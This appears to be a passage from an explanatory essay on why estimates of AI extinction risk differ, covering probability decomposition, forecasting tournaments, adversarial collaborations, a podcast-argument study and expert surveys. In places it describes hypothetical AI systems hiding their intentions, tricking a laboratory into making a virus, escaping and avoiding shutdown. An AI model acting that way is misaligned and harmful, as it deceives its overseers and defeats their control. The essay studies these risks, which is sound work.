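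Yudkowsky's example is Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination, which the election forecaster Nate Silver had divided into stages that Trump seemed unlikely to get through. By late March of that year, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance. To match the markets, Arbital suggests, a forecaster would have needed something like 80% for his winning enough delegates and 90% for his getting through the convention if he did. Both figures would have sounded rash without the markets to back them up, but Trump became the nominee. (One nomination can't show that the method usually fails, of course.)

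*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky on how multi-stage forecasts go wrong. A forecaster who reaches the fourth stage should imagine a world in which the first three have already happened, and ask what else would have to be true of that world. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver kept his initial opinion of Trump when estimating the later stages, even though winning all spring would have been evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate. Even people who know the rule find it hard to change their minds enough in response to events they are only imagining.

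The effect can be large. Suppose Leila thinks there is an even chance that superintelligence is hard to survive or easy to survive. In a hard world each of the four survival stories has a 98% chance of failing, and in an easy world each has a 40% chance. Taken separately, then, each story has a 69% chance of failing, and 0.69⁴ is about 23%. But her actual probability of doom is

0.5 × 0.98⁴ + 0.5 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47%.

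The first calculation is wrong because each failure is evidence that the world is hard, which makes the next failure more likely. After the first three stories fail, Leila should be about 94% sure that the world is hard. The chances of each story failing, given that the earlier ones failed, are 69%, 81%, 90% and 94%, which multiply to 47%.

The estimate of 2.6% may suffer from the same problem. The reviewer gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will make AI safe and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that researchers will find something that does. But if ordinary training has produced a superintelligence that would try to kill everyone, alignment is harder than the reviewer expected. Lowering the second 70% to 50% for that reason raises the total to 4.3%. Also cutting the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 30% raises it to 7.6%.

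A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, as Carlsmith acknowledges about his own. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise requires. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland says that Carlsmith's framing may push both Carlsmith and his readers towards low estimates, because it concentrates on avoiding a catastrophe. Lifland would rather consider what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares similarly thinks it may be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, so that any one of several failures would be enough to cause catastrophe.

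Suppose that reaching safety takes four achievements, such as aligning the first superintelligence and then stopping reckless groups from building a worse one, and that each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones succeed. Humanity then has a 41% chance of reaching safety and a 59% chance of remaining in danger or worse, even though each achievement is likely. Moderate probabilities at each step produce a high estimate of risk if safety requires every step to succeed, but a low one if catastrophe requires every step to fail.

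The number of steps also affects the probability. Liron Shapira, who debates AI doom online, lists 11 claims and says that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one. A listener who gave each claim a 10% chance of being true, if the others were false, would put doom at 31%. With only four survival stories to consider, the same listener would put it at 66%. The subject has no natural division into steps. A blogger who went through Shapira's list gave no figure for the sixth claim because it seemed to repeat the fifth, and split the seventh into three.

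### What a vivid story hides

Multiplication is still valid. The formula for four failures is a theorem, so a wrong total comes from using the wrong numbers or leaving out some of the routes. Carlsmith discusses the objection himself and replies that using very few premises, or simply guessing the answer, can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. Some events do require many conditions. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check was weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six premises.

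The conjunction fallacy is a well-known error in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky describes it in *Burdensome Details*: people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. In one experiment, 68% of the subjects thought it more likely that President Reagan would both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. The cut seemed in character for Reagan, so adding it made the prediction more believable even though it lowered the probability.

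Stories about doom can affect a listener in the same way. In one such story, a superintelligence hides its intentions, designs a virus, tricks a laboratory into making it and kills everyone within a week. The story is easy to picture, and each new detail makes it easier. But as the reviewer notes, the system might need experiments that it couldn't run in secret, and there might be no cheap technology that kills everyone. Someone who hears the story as a whole may never ask how likely those steps are unless they have to give each one a probability.

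Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their argument doesn't depend on any particular story. Someone playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. If superintelligence outmatches humanity the way Stockfish outmatches a human player, the details of the virus don't matter. The reviewer objects that real life differs from chess, because groups that conquered others usually had armies and the means to run huge numbers of experiments, as well as clever ideas.

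Listing many routes to extinction can inflate an estimate of its probability as easily as listing many stages can shrink it. The estimate is too high if it simply adds the probabilities of routes that could occur together. For ten routes with a probability of 5% each, adding gives 50%, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 40% if the routes are independent, and could be as low as 5% if all ten would happen in the same few futures.

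Estimating the risk in more than one way gives partial protection. Separately from the six premises, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance that AGI out of control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, compared with 1% from the six premises. The later deadline and the routes to catastrophe that the six premises exclude may each explain some of the gap. Multiplying the group's median answers to the six premises gives only 0.2%, because a group's median answers need not multiply to its median total. An outsider who built a forecast from those medians would therefore be even more optimistic than the forecasters themselves.

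The same probability can also seem too low or too high depending on which outcome a person treats as the default. After Carlsmith posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Bensinger commented that a 5% risk meant being about 95% confident that no such disaster would happen before 2070. That seemed to him like a lot of confidence, and he thought safety was the outcome that needed an argument. Carlsmith was inclined to think 5% too high, because his scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go" and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

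### Why near-certainty needs a different model

To reach 95% with the four survival stories, a person must give each story about a 98.7% chance of failing. To reach it with Carlsmith's six premises, they must consider each premise about 99.1% likely. Someone slightly more worried than Carlsmith at every step would still be far below 95%. Adding ten percentage points to each of his figures, up to a maximum of 100%, raises the total only to about 13%.

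One plausible way to survive is enough to rule out near-certainty of doom. If a person at 95% came to think that a ban had a 30% chance of working, and changed nothing else, their probability of doom would fall to about 67%. Someone who stays near 95% must therefore think that every proposed way to survive is very unlikely to work. That would be an odd coincidence if the reasons were unrelated, but it makes sense if one belief counts against several of the proposals at once.

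Yudkowsky and Soares hold one such belief, that good behaviour in weaker systems is weak evidence of what a superintelligence will do. Evolution gave people a liking for sex because it led to children, but people became clever enough to invent contraception and could then have sex without having children. They argue that training likewise gives an AI system a mixture of drives that happen to produce the behaviour its makers reward, and that a much more intelligent system would find other ways to satisfy those drives. If this is right, harmless goals are unlikely, and detection methods that work on today's systems may fail on the first one able to kill everybody. Accidents would also be much less useful as warnings. A system capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, so any early disaster would come from a much weaker system, and governments might respond by restricting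 only systems of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares still hope for a ban, and are nearly certain of extinction only if there isn't one.

The reviewer instead expects that in those years developers will reward a system for good behaviour in a wide range of situations, much as one might train a rat with food and electric shocks, and will keep doing so as it becomes more capable. Each generation of AI would help align the next. A system able to take over the world would have less capable predecessors with similar desires, and some would try something terrible and fail. The reviewer expects warnings worse than Chernobyl before any AI could take over, and gives them about an even chance of leading to a ban. The reviewer's figures of 70%, 70% and 60% all depend on humanity getting several separate chances to correct its course.

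Leila's example shows how much her probability of doom depends on which of two such pictures she accepts. It would rise from 47% to 88% if she became 95% sure that the world is hard, and fall to 7% if she became 95% sure that it is easy. In both cases, she would still give each survival story the same chance within each kind of world. Learning that one story is a little more plausible than she thought would change her estimate far less than evidence about which world she is in.

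Image generators had to get many things right, from shadows to hands, but these problems weren't independent, and the same methods solved many of them together. Someone who multiplied the chances of solving each one might have wrongly concluded that the programs would never work. That is a reason to distrust pessimists who list all the separate things alignment must get right. But developers improved image generators through years of bad pictures that hurt nobody. People who put the risk of extinction near 95% expect no such practice with superintelligence, because they think the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

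## Where experts' reasoning diverges

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their reviewer that human extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about how AI systems will behave and how many chances people will get to correct their mistakes. Research and experience could bring other experts closer together if they differ in the same way, but may not help if they differ in their values. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice asked forecasters with opposing views to argue with each other. More recently, three business-school researchers used language models to break down the arguments that guests had made on a popular podcast.

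### Four months of debate

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 come from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

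Experts and superforecasters disagreed about more than AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear and biological dangers, but the difference was most pronounced for AI, where their median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups also differed on the chance of an AI catastrophe that some people might survive, with a median of 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

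These medians don't show the disagreement within each group. At least two of the experts put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, and the institute later recruited them as sceptics. But neither group as a whole persuaded the other much.

Alexander suspected that the debate had not been good enough. He wrote that many participants had probably never met the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Field later surveyed AI experts about their familiarity with such arguments. Some participants who knew the arguments may also have presented them badly. One of them, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think recent AI progress was hype, and was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

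### What the short-term forecasts showed

The two groups couldn't persuade each other, but their records might show which of them to believe. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

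| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the true figure is much lower because all four depend on how fast AI improves in general.

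The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

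Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute also found that the people with the best short-term records were about as worried about long-term risks as everyone else.

So the record doesn't settle whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. It gives superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates if they assumed slow progress in AI, but not if they assumed that killing everyone would be hard even for very capable AI. A further test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that by then the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI exists.

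### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, before Alexander published his criticism that July, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive project that could test it. The project's report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes the 22 participants as generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the risk. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

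For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants discuss AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

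They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their definition was narrower than usual and covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which people lived on under AI control would not count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
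| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic ended up close to the least worried member of the other group. The sceptics' own estimates also differed enormously, since 2% is 20,000 times 0.0001%.

Even the small convergence in the medians owed little to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (One more corrected a typing error.)

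Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement, since participants could summarise the opposing arguments well. However, the sceptics had already spent months in the tournament without being persuaded, so the project selected people who were hard to persuade. Someone new to the subject might move much further. Scholars in other fields can be hard to persuade too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described a change in beliefs, while 24% described none and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

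### Questions that might change their minds

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of a larger question. The institute wanted questions that would be answered by 2030, and it gave more weight to likely developments than to dramatic but unlikely ones.

Answering a question can narrow two people's disagreement only under certain conditions. Suppose Nora puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Victor puts it at 1%. Nora thinks there is an 80% chance that by 2030 evaluators will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Victor thinks the chance is 10%.

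| | Nora's estimate | Victor's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If evaluators find such a system | 28% | 5.5% | 22.5 points |
| If they don't | 13% | 0.5% | 12.5 points |

Either result would narrow the gap, because either would surprise one of them. If Nora and Victor had agreed on how likely the discovery was, they could not expect it to bring them closer. A consistent person's current estimate equals the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. The average gap would therefore stay at 24 points, unless one result would make Victor more worried than Nora.

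One of the best questions the participants found asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%. The participants and organisers had considered roughly 250 ideas, chosen 33 for quick forecasts and studied four in depth.

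The answer to a question can change one person's estimate considerably but do little to reduce disagreement between two people. For at least half of each group, concerned and sceptical, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question at least 5 to 10% as informative as being told outright whether AI would cause a catastrophe. They give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. If it happened, her estimate would fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. But the concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. A breakthrough in alignment might reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' estimates, since the sceptics hadn't expected a catastrophe anyway.

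AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities often come up in this debate, but they were weak cruxes. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence than because people conform.

These results show that the short-term questions the participants thought of explain little of the disagreement. A better question may exist, and some of the disagreement may be about events after 2030.

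### A longer horizon and a broader outcome

Both groups thought AI would probably become very capable by 2100. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by then was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But some sceptics argued that an AI system would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still need people. The groups disagreed most about when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

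The concerned and sceptical participants gave much closer estimates when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of them was 40% among the concerned participants and 30% among the sceptics.

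The institute lengthened the period and broadened the outcome at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more. It also asked participants for the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 32% and 1%, so moving from extinction to mass death still left a large gap when the deadline was 2100. The extra nine centuries probably did more to close the gap, although including very low well-being may also have helped.

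The two groups' agreement about the next thousand years may have little practical value. A danger that arrives in the 2400s leaves far more time to prepare than one in the 2040s. Nobody has a tested record of forecasting over centuries, and many participants in both groups stressed that their long-term forecasts were very uncertain.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that aren't about AI. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity is unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that most continents lost their large mammals after humans arrived. Sceptics also tended to doubt that an argument with several theoretical steps can predict the future. They would take a real AI system resisting shutdown much more seriously than an argument that one eventually will.

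### Breaking arguments into premises

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied people who had mostly never debated one another. The study used 491 episodes, released between 2018 and March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews that often cover AI.

Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, picked out the conclusions and listed the premises behind each one. When an argument made sense only with a premise the speaker had left out, the models added it. About three-quarters of conclusions needed at least one such addition. At each step, DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

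On existential risk, the models identified 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different person gives 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as conclusions that one person could not hold together.

For those pairs, the models searched for clashing premises and separated root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers settled the root. For example, two people might disagree about whether AI will be dangerous in 2040 only because one of them thinks it will still be weak then. Their disagreement about how powerful AI will be is the root, and their disagreement about the danger is derivative.

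Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five kinds. The examples in this table are invented, and the percentages are averages over the 7,477 pairs in which the models found a clash.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Racing makes developers neglect safety | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will exist by 2040 | 10.7% | 25.7% |
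| Factual | Several companies are trying to build it | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be terrible | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | "Control" means being able to switch a system off | 5.5% | 4.0% |

If disagreements arose at random among the premises, the last two columns would match. Instead, speakers often disagreed about forecasts, though they made few of them, and disputed relatively few of their many factual claims. Claims about values also caused fewer disagreements than their number would suggest.

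Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by causal story. The most common pessimistic story, in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. On the optimistic side, 10 speakers said there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and another six arguments relied on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas evolution produced ours. The researchers think much of this disagreement is about whether the makers of AI decide how it behaves or its behaviour emerges in ways they can't foresee.

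### LeCun and Yampolskiy compared

One pair is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. In the models' analysis, LeCun concludes that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures, while Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine.

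The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, three of which were root disagreements. One of these three is about how AI will develop. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with developers first building systems as smart as a cat and adding guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving until they modify themselves, while malicious people also try to misuse them. The four non-root disagreements all follow from this one. In one of them, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer by refining its design over decades, while Yampolskiy says that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug.

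Another root of their disagreement was causal. LeCun thinks people can use good AI systems against rogue ones, whereas Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster would leave no second chance. The models labelled the third root factual. LeCun says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, and Yampolskiy gives the same reply as before.

The "factual" label is questionable here. Yampolskiy can accept everything LeCun says about history and still deny that the pattern will hold for a failure that nobody survives, so their disagreement may be about the future. Some of the 19% of root disagreements labelled factual may therefore belong with the forecasts or causes.

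The conclusions are also less opposed than they look, since someone could think both that gradual development will keep the risk low and that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Koçak and colleagues say the two men don't differ in values, because both treat extinction as unacceptable. But people who agree on that can still disagree about how low the risk must be. Engineers made turbojets safe enough to fly while knowing some would fail. Yampolskiy rejects that standard for a technology that could kill everyone, and evidence about how AI works can't settle which standard is right.

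### Whether values matter little

Both the institute's 2023 project and the podcast study suggest that experts disagree mainly about what will happen and why, and secondarily about what is good. But not all of Fridman's podcast guests are experts on AI, and one of the pairs on existential risk matched the film director Alex Garland with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The 9,182 pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, so a guest who drew several conclusions appears in hundreds of pairs. The main pattern held when Koçak and colleagues accounted for this repetition in their uncertainty estimates, with the causal share of disagreements still exceeding the causal share of premises by between 6 and 17 percentage points.

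The use of language models is another source of error. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. But the students checked the arguments against summaries written by language models, and they didn't check how the models later classified the disagreements. DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict in 74% of cases and traced it to exactly the same premises in 60%. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its kind about 85% of the time. Errors on this scale wouldn't necessarily overturn the result. If one in five of the causal, forecast and factual roots were really about values, the share for values would rise from 11% to 28%, still behind causes at 32%.

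A more serious objection is that people often don't state their values. Speakers left unstated 42.5% of the evaluative premises that the models identified, compared with about 9% of the factual ones, so a transcript might show little sign of a disagreement about values. Koçak and colleagues reply first that their method adds the missing premises, so it can still detect disagreements about unstated values. It did so when the same models analysed arguments about AI and human relationships, where values made up about 30% of the roots. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of a chatbot company, said that most conversations with her product made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute this, but preferred real human company.

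This comparison is good evidence that the method can detect a disagreement about values when an argument depends on one, but the method can't detect a value that only made the speaker more willing to believe a forecast. Someone who badly wants the cures AI might bring may find reassuring predictions easier to accept, without using the cures as a premise. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they study the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions.

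Their second reply is that the institute's adversarial collaboration, published in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, reached the same conclusion after giving unstated values every opportunity to surface. This is weaker support, because the institute asked participants for a probability and then for questions whose answers would change it. How bad extinction would be doesn't affect how likely it is, so a difference in values had little chance to appear. Rosenberg and colleagues also leave open how much the participants' beliefs came from rational argument and how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the truth.

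Some disagreements are about what counts as evidence, rather than about the world or what is good. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses, and he dismissed them as religious speculation. Yudkowsky described a sequence of events in which an AI system finds a security flaw, escapes and improves itself unobserved. The models recorded a factual disagreement and a causal one, but Koçak and colleagues comment that the two men partly disagree about what may count as evidence. The institute's sceptics had similar doubts about theoretical arguments. The podcast study has no separate category for this kind of disagreement, so its percentages can't show how common it is. People can disagree in this way even when they know all the same facts, because they give those facts different weight.

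Values are likely to matter more when people decide what to do. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both told Fridman that automation will eliminate jobs, but Dalio called for an emergency plan and Altman saw no cause for concern. Two of their four root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average requires urgent action for those it harms. Values can also divide people over extinction risk. Two ministers might both put the risk of extinction from a new AI system at 1% and agree about everything the system could do. One might approve it because it would probably discover new medicines, while the other might refuse because she thinks no medicine is worth a 1% chance of killing everyone.

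## Familiarity, selection, habits of reasoning and new evidence

Two people can hear the same argument about AI and respond differently because of what they have already read, whom they work with, or how much proof they want before believing something so strange. Politics may matter too. Since 2023, concern about extinction has risen among American liberals but hardly at all among conservatives. None of these influences shows whether the argument is sound, but an estimate that mostly reflects a person's friends or employer is poor evidence about AI.

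### What AI experts have read

Field emailed 1,090 people who study AI or work on it, and 111 (about 10%) answered. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Field calls this combination the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

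People with the tool view knew less about AI safety. Two of the four safety terms were "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things as a means to them, such as their own survival, and "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence, where 29% of those who knew the term thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

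Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but the data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field's abstract also understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as only 21%, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. A table shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 37% therefore knew at least a little about it, and an unknown number of the 63% had come across the name.

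Another problem is that the sample included very few safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. Their average answers to the nine statements all match multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for "catastrophic risks from AI are overstated", while academics averaged 3.27. They also knew the safety terms much better than anyone else. Seven such people could produce a good part of the correlation on their own, even if familiarity made no difference to the other hundred or so respondents.

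Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which came first. Learning about AI safety may make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it than people who find the idea silly. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) has the same ambiguity. About 40% of the students agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. Perhaps the class alarmed them, or students who expected AI to change the world were more eager to take it.

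A third possibility is that knowing the terms mostly shows which writers a person has read. In Field's survey, most respondents knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed with a similar idea, that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI. A sceptic could also have thought hard about whether machines will seek power, rejected the idea, and still scored as unfamiliar with the term.

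The survey included an experiment that might have shown whether reading about the risks causes concern. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, explained the worry about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used for comparison, was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If reading warnings raises concern, it should have risen more among those who read the warnings than among those who read the Wired article. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field could not show that any of the passages had an effect.

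Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust and that people find it hard to change their minds. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, and few people would revise their view of a subject close to their own work that quickly, whether or not they were being reasonable.

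Safety researchers can think that sceptics haven't read the arguments, while sceptics can think that worried people don't understand the technology, and both could be partly right. The most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. The 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

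### The audience at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 gave people more information than a five-minute passage. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Kestin questioned him for about 35, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

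The audience was already worried before the event. Using the midpoint of each answer band, Kestin and Soares calculate a mean probability of 50.5%, about three times the mean that AI researchers gave in 2023. After the event, the mean was 56.9%, and the median had moved up one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

How people changed depended on how much they had known about the subject beforehand.

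| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had known nothing.) The drop in worry among experts comes from two people, too few to show that experts in general would have become less worried. The evidence for a rise among newcomers is much stronger.

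Hearing arguments for AI extinction risk can make people more concerned, at least briefly. It is unknown whether the effect lasts, because nobody surveyed the attendees again later. Some may have given higher estimates out of politeness to a speaker who clearly wanted them, though the survey was anonymous. The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people whose estimates had just jumped might have understated how much they knew beforehand.

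Before the event, there was no significant relation between audience members' familiarity with the subject and their estimates, and afterwards the people who had known least tended to give the highest figures. If learning steadily raised concern, the well-read should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, so this is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to read more. It isn't strong evidence, because everyone in the audience had chosen to come. Newcomers who choose to attend an event about AI killing everyone are probably more worried than most newcomers, and that could hide a real effect of reading in the wider population.

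Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares took this to mean that people understood the question better. They may be right, but an hour with an able advocate can also make a listener surer than the evidence warrants. Someone who then read the best replies to Soares might have lowered their estimate, or kept it with less confidence. The experts had presumably already met many of the arguments on both sides, which may be why so few of them changed their estimates.

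### Who stays to hear the rest of the argument

Someone who keeps reading won't meet a fair sample of arguments. One LessWrong user complained that the forum has far more arguments for alignment being hard than for its being easy. This could happen whether or not alignment is hard, because a person who becomes convinced that everyone may die has a strong motive to write about it and send the best essays to friends, while a person who decides the danger is imaginary will usually turn to other work. But the forum's users may also favor good arguments, and those may happen to be the pessimistic ones.

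Communities select people as well as arguments. For example, the case for a claim might come in five rounds, each of which would convince 70% of any group of people, whatever they thought of the earlier rounds. If a thousand people hear the first round, and at each stage those who aren't convinced lose interest and leave, about 240 will hear the fifth round and 168 of them will accept the claim. A believer can then truthfully say that 70% of those who have heard the whole case accept it. But if all thousand had heard all five rounds, only the same 168, or about 17%, would have accepted every step.

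The believers would have another reason to feel secure. Each sceptic rejected one particular step that 70% of people find convincing, so each objection would look weak to most people who had considered it, even if the claim were false.

*In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a comment on a forum for effective altruism, applies the worry to the case for AI risk. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and many people who work on AI safety belong to it.) The commenter thinks that members underrate how much of the case rests on qualitative argument, including the claims that almost any goal can go with high intelligence and that most goals lead to power-seeking. Frequent experiments would soon expose a mistaken consensus, but arguments about systems that don't exist yet can't be tested as directly. Agreement among the people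 who have stayed to discuss them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

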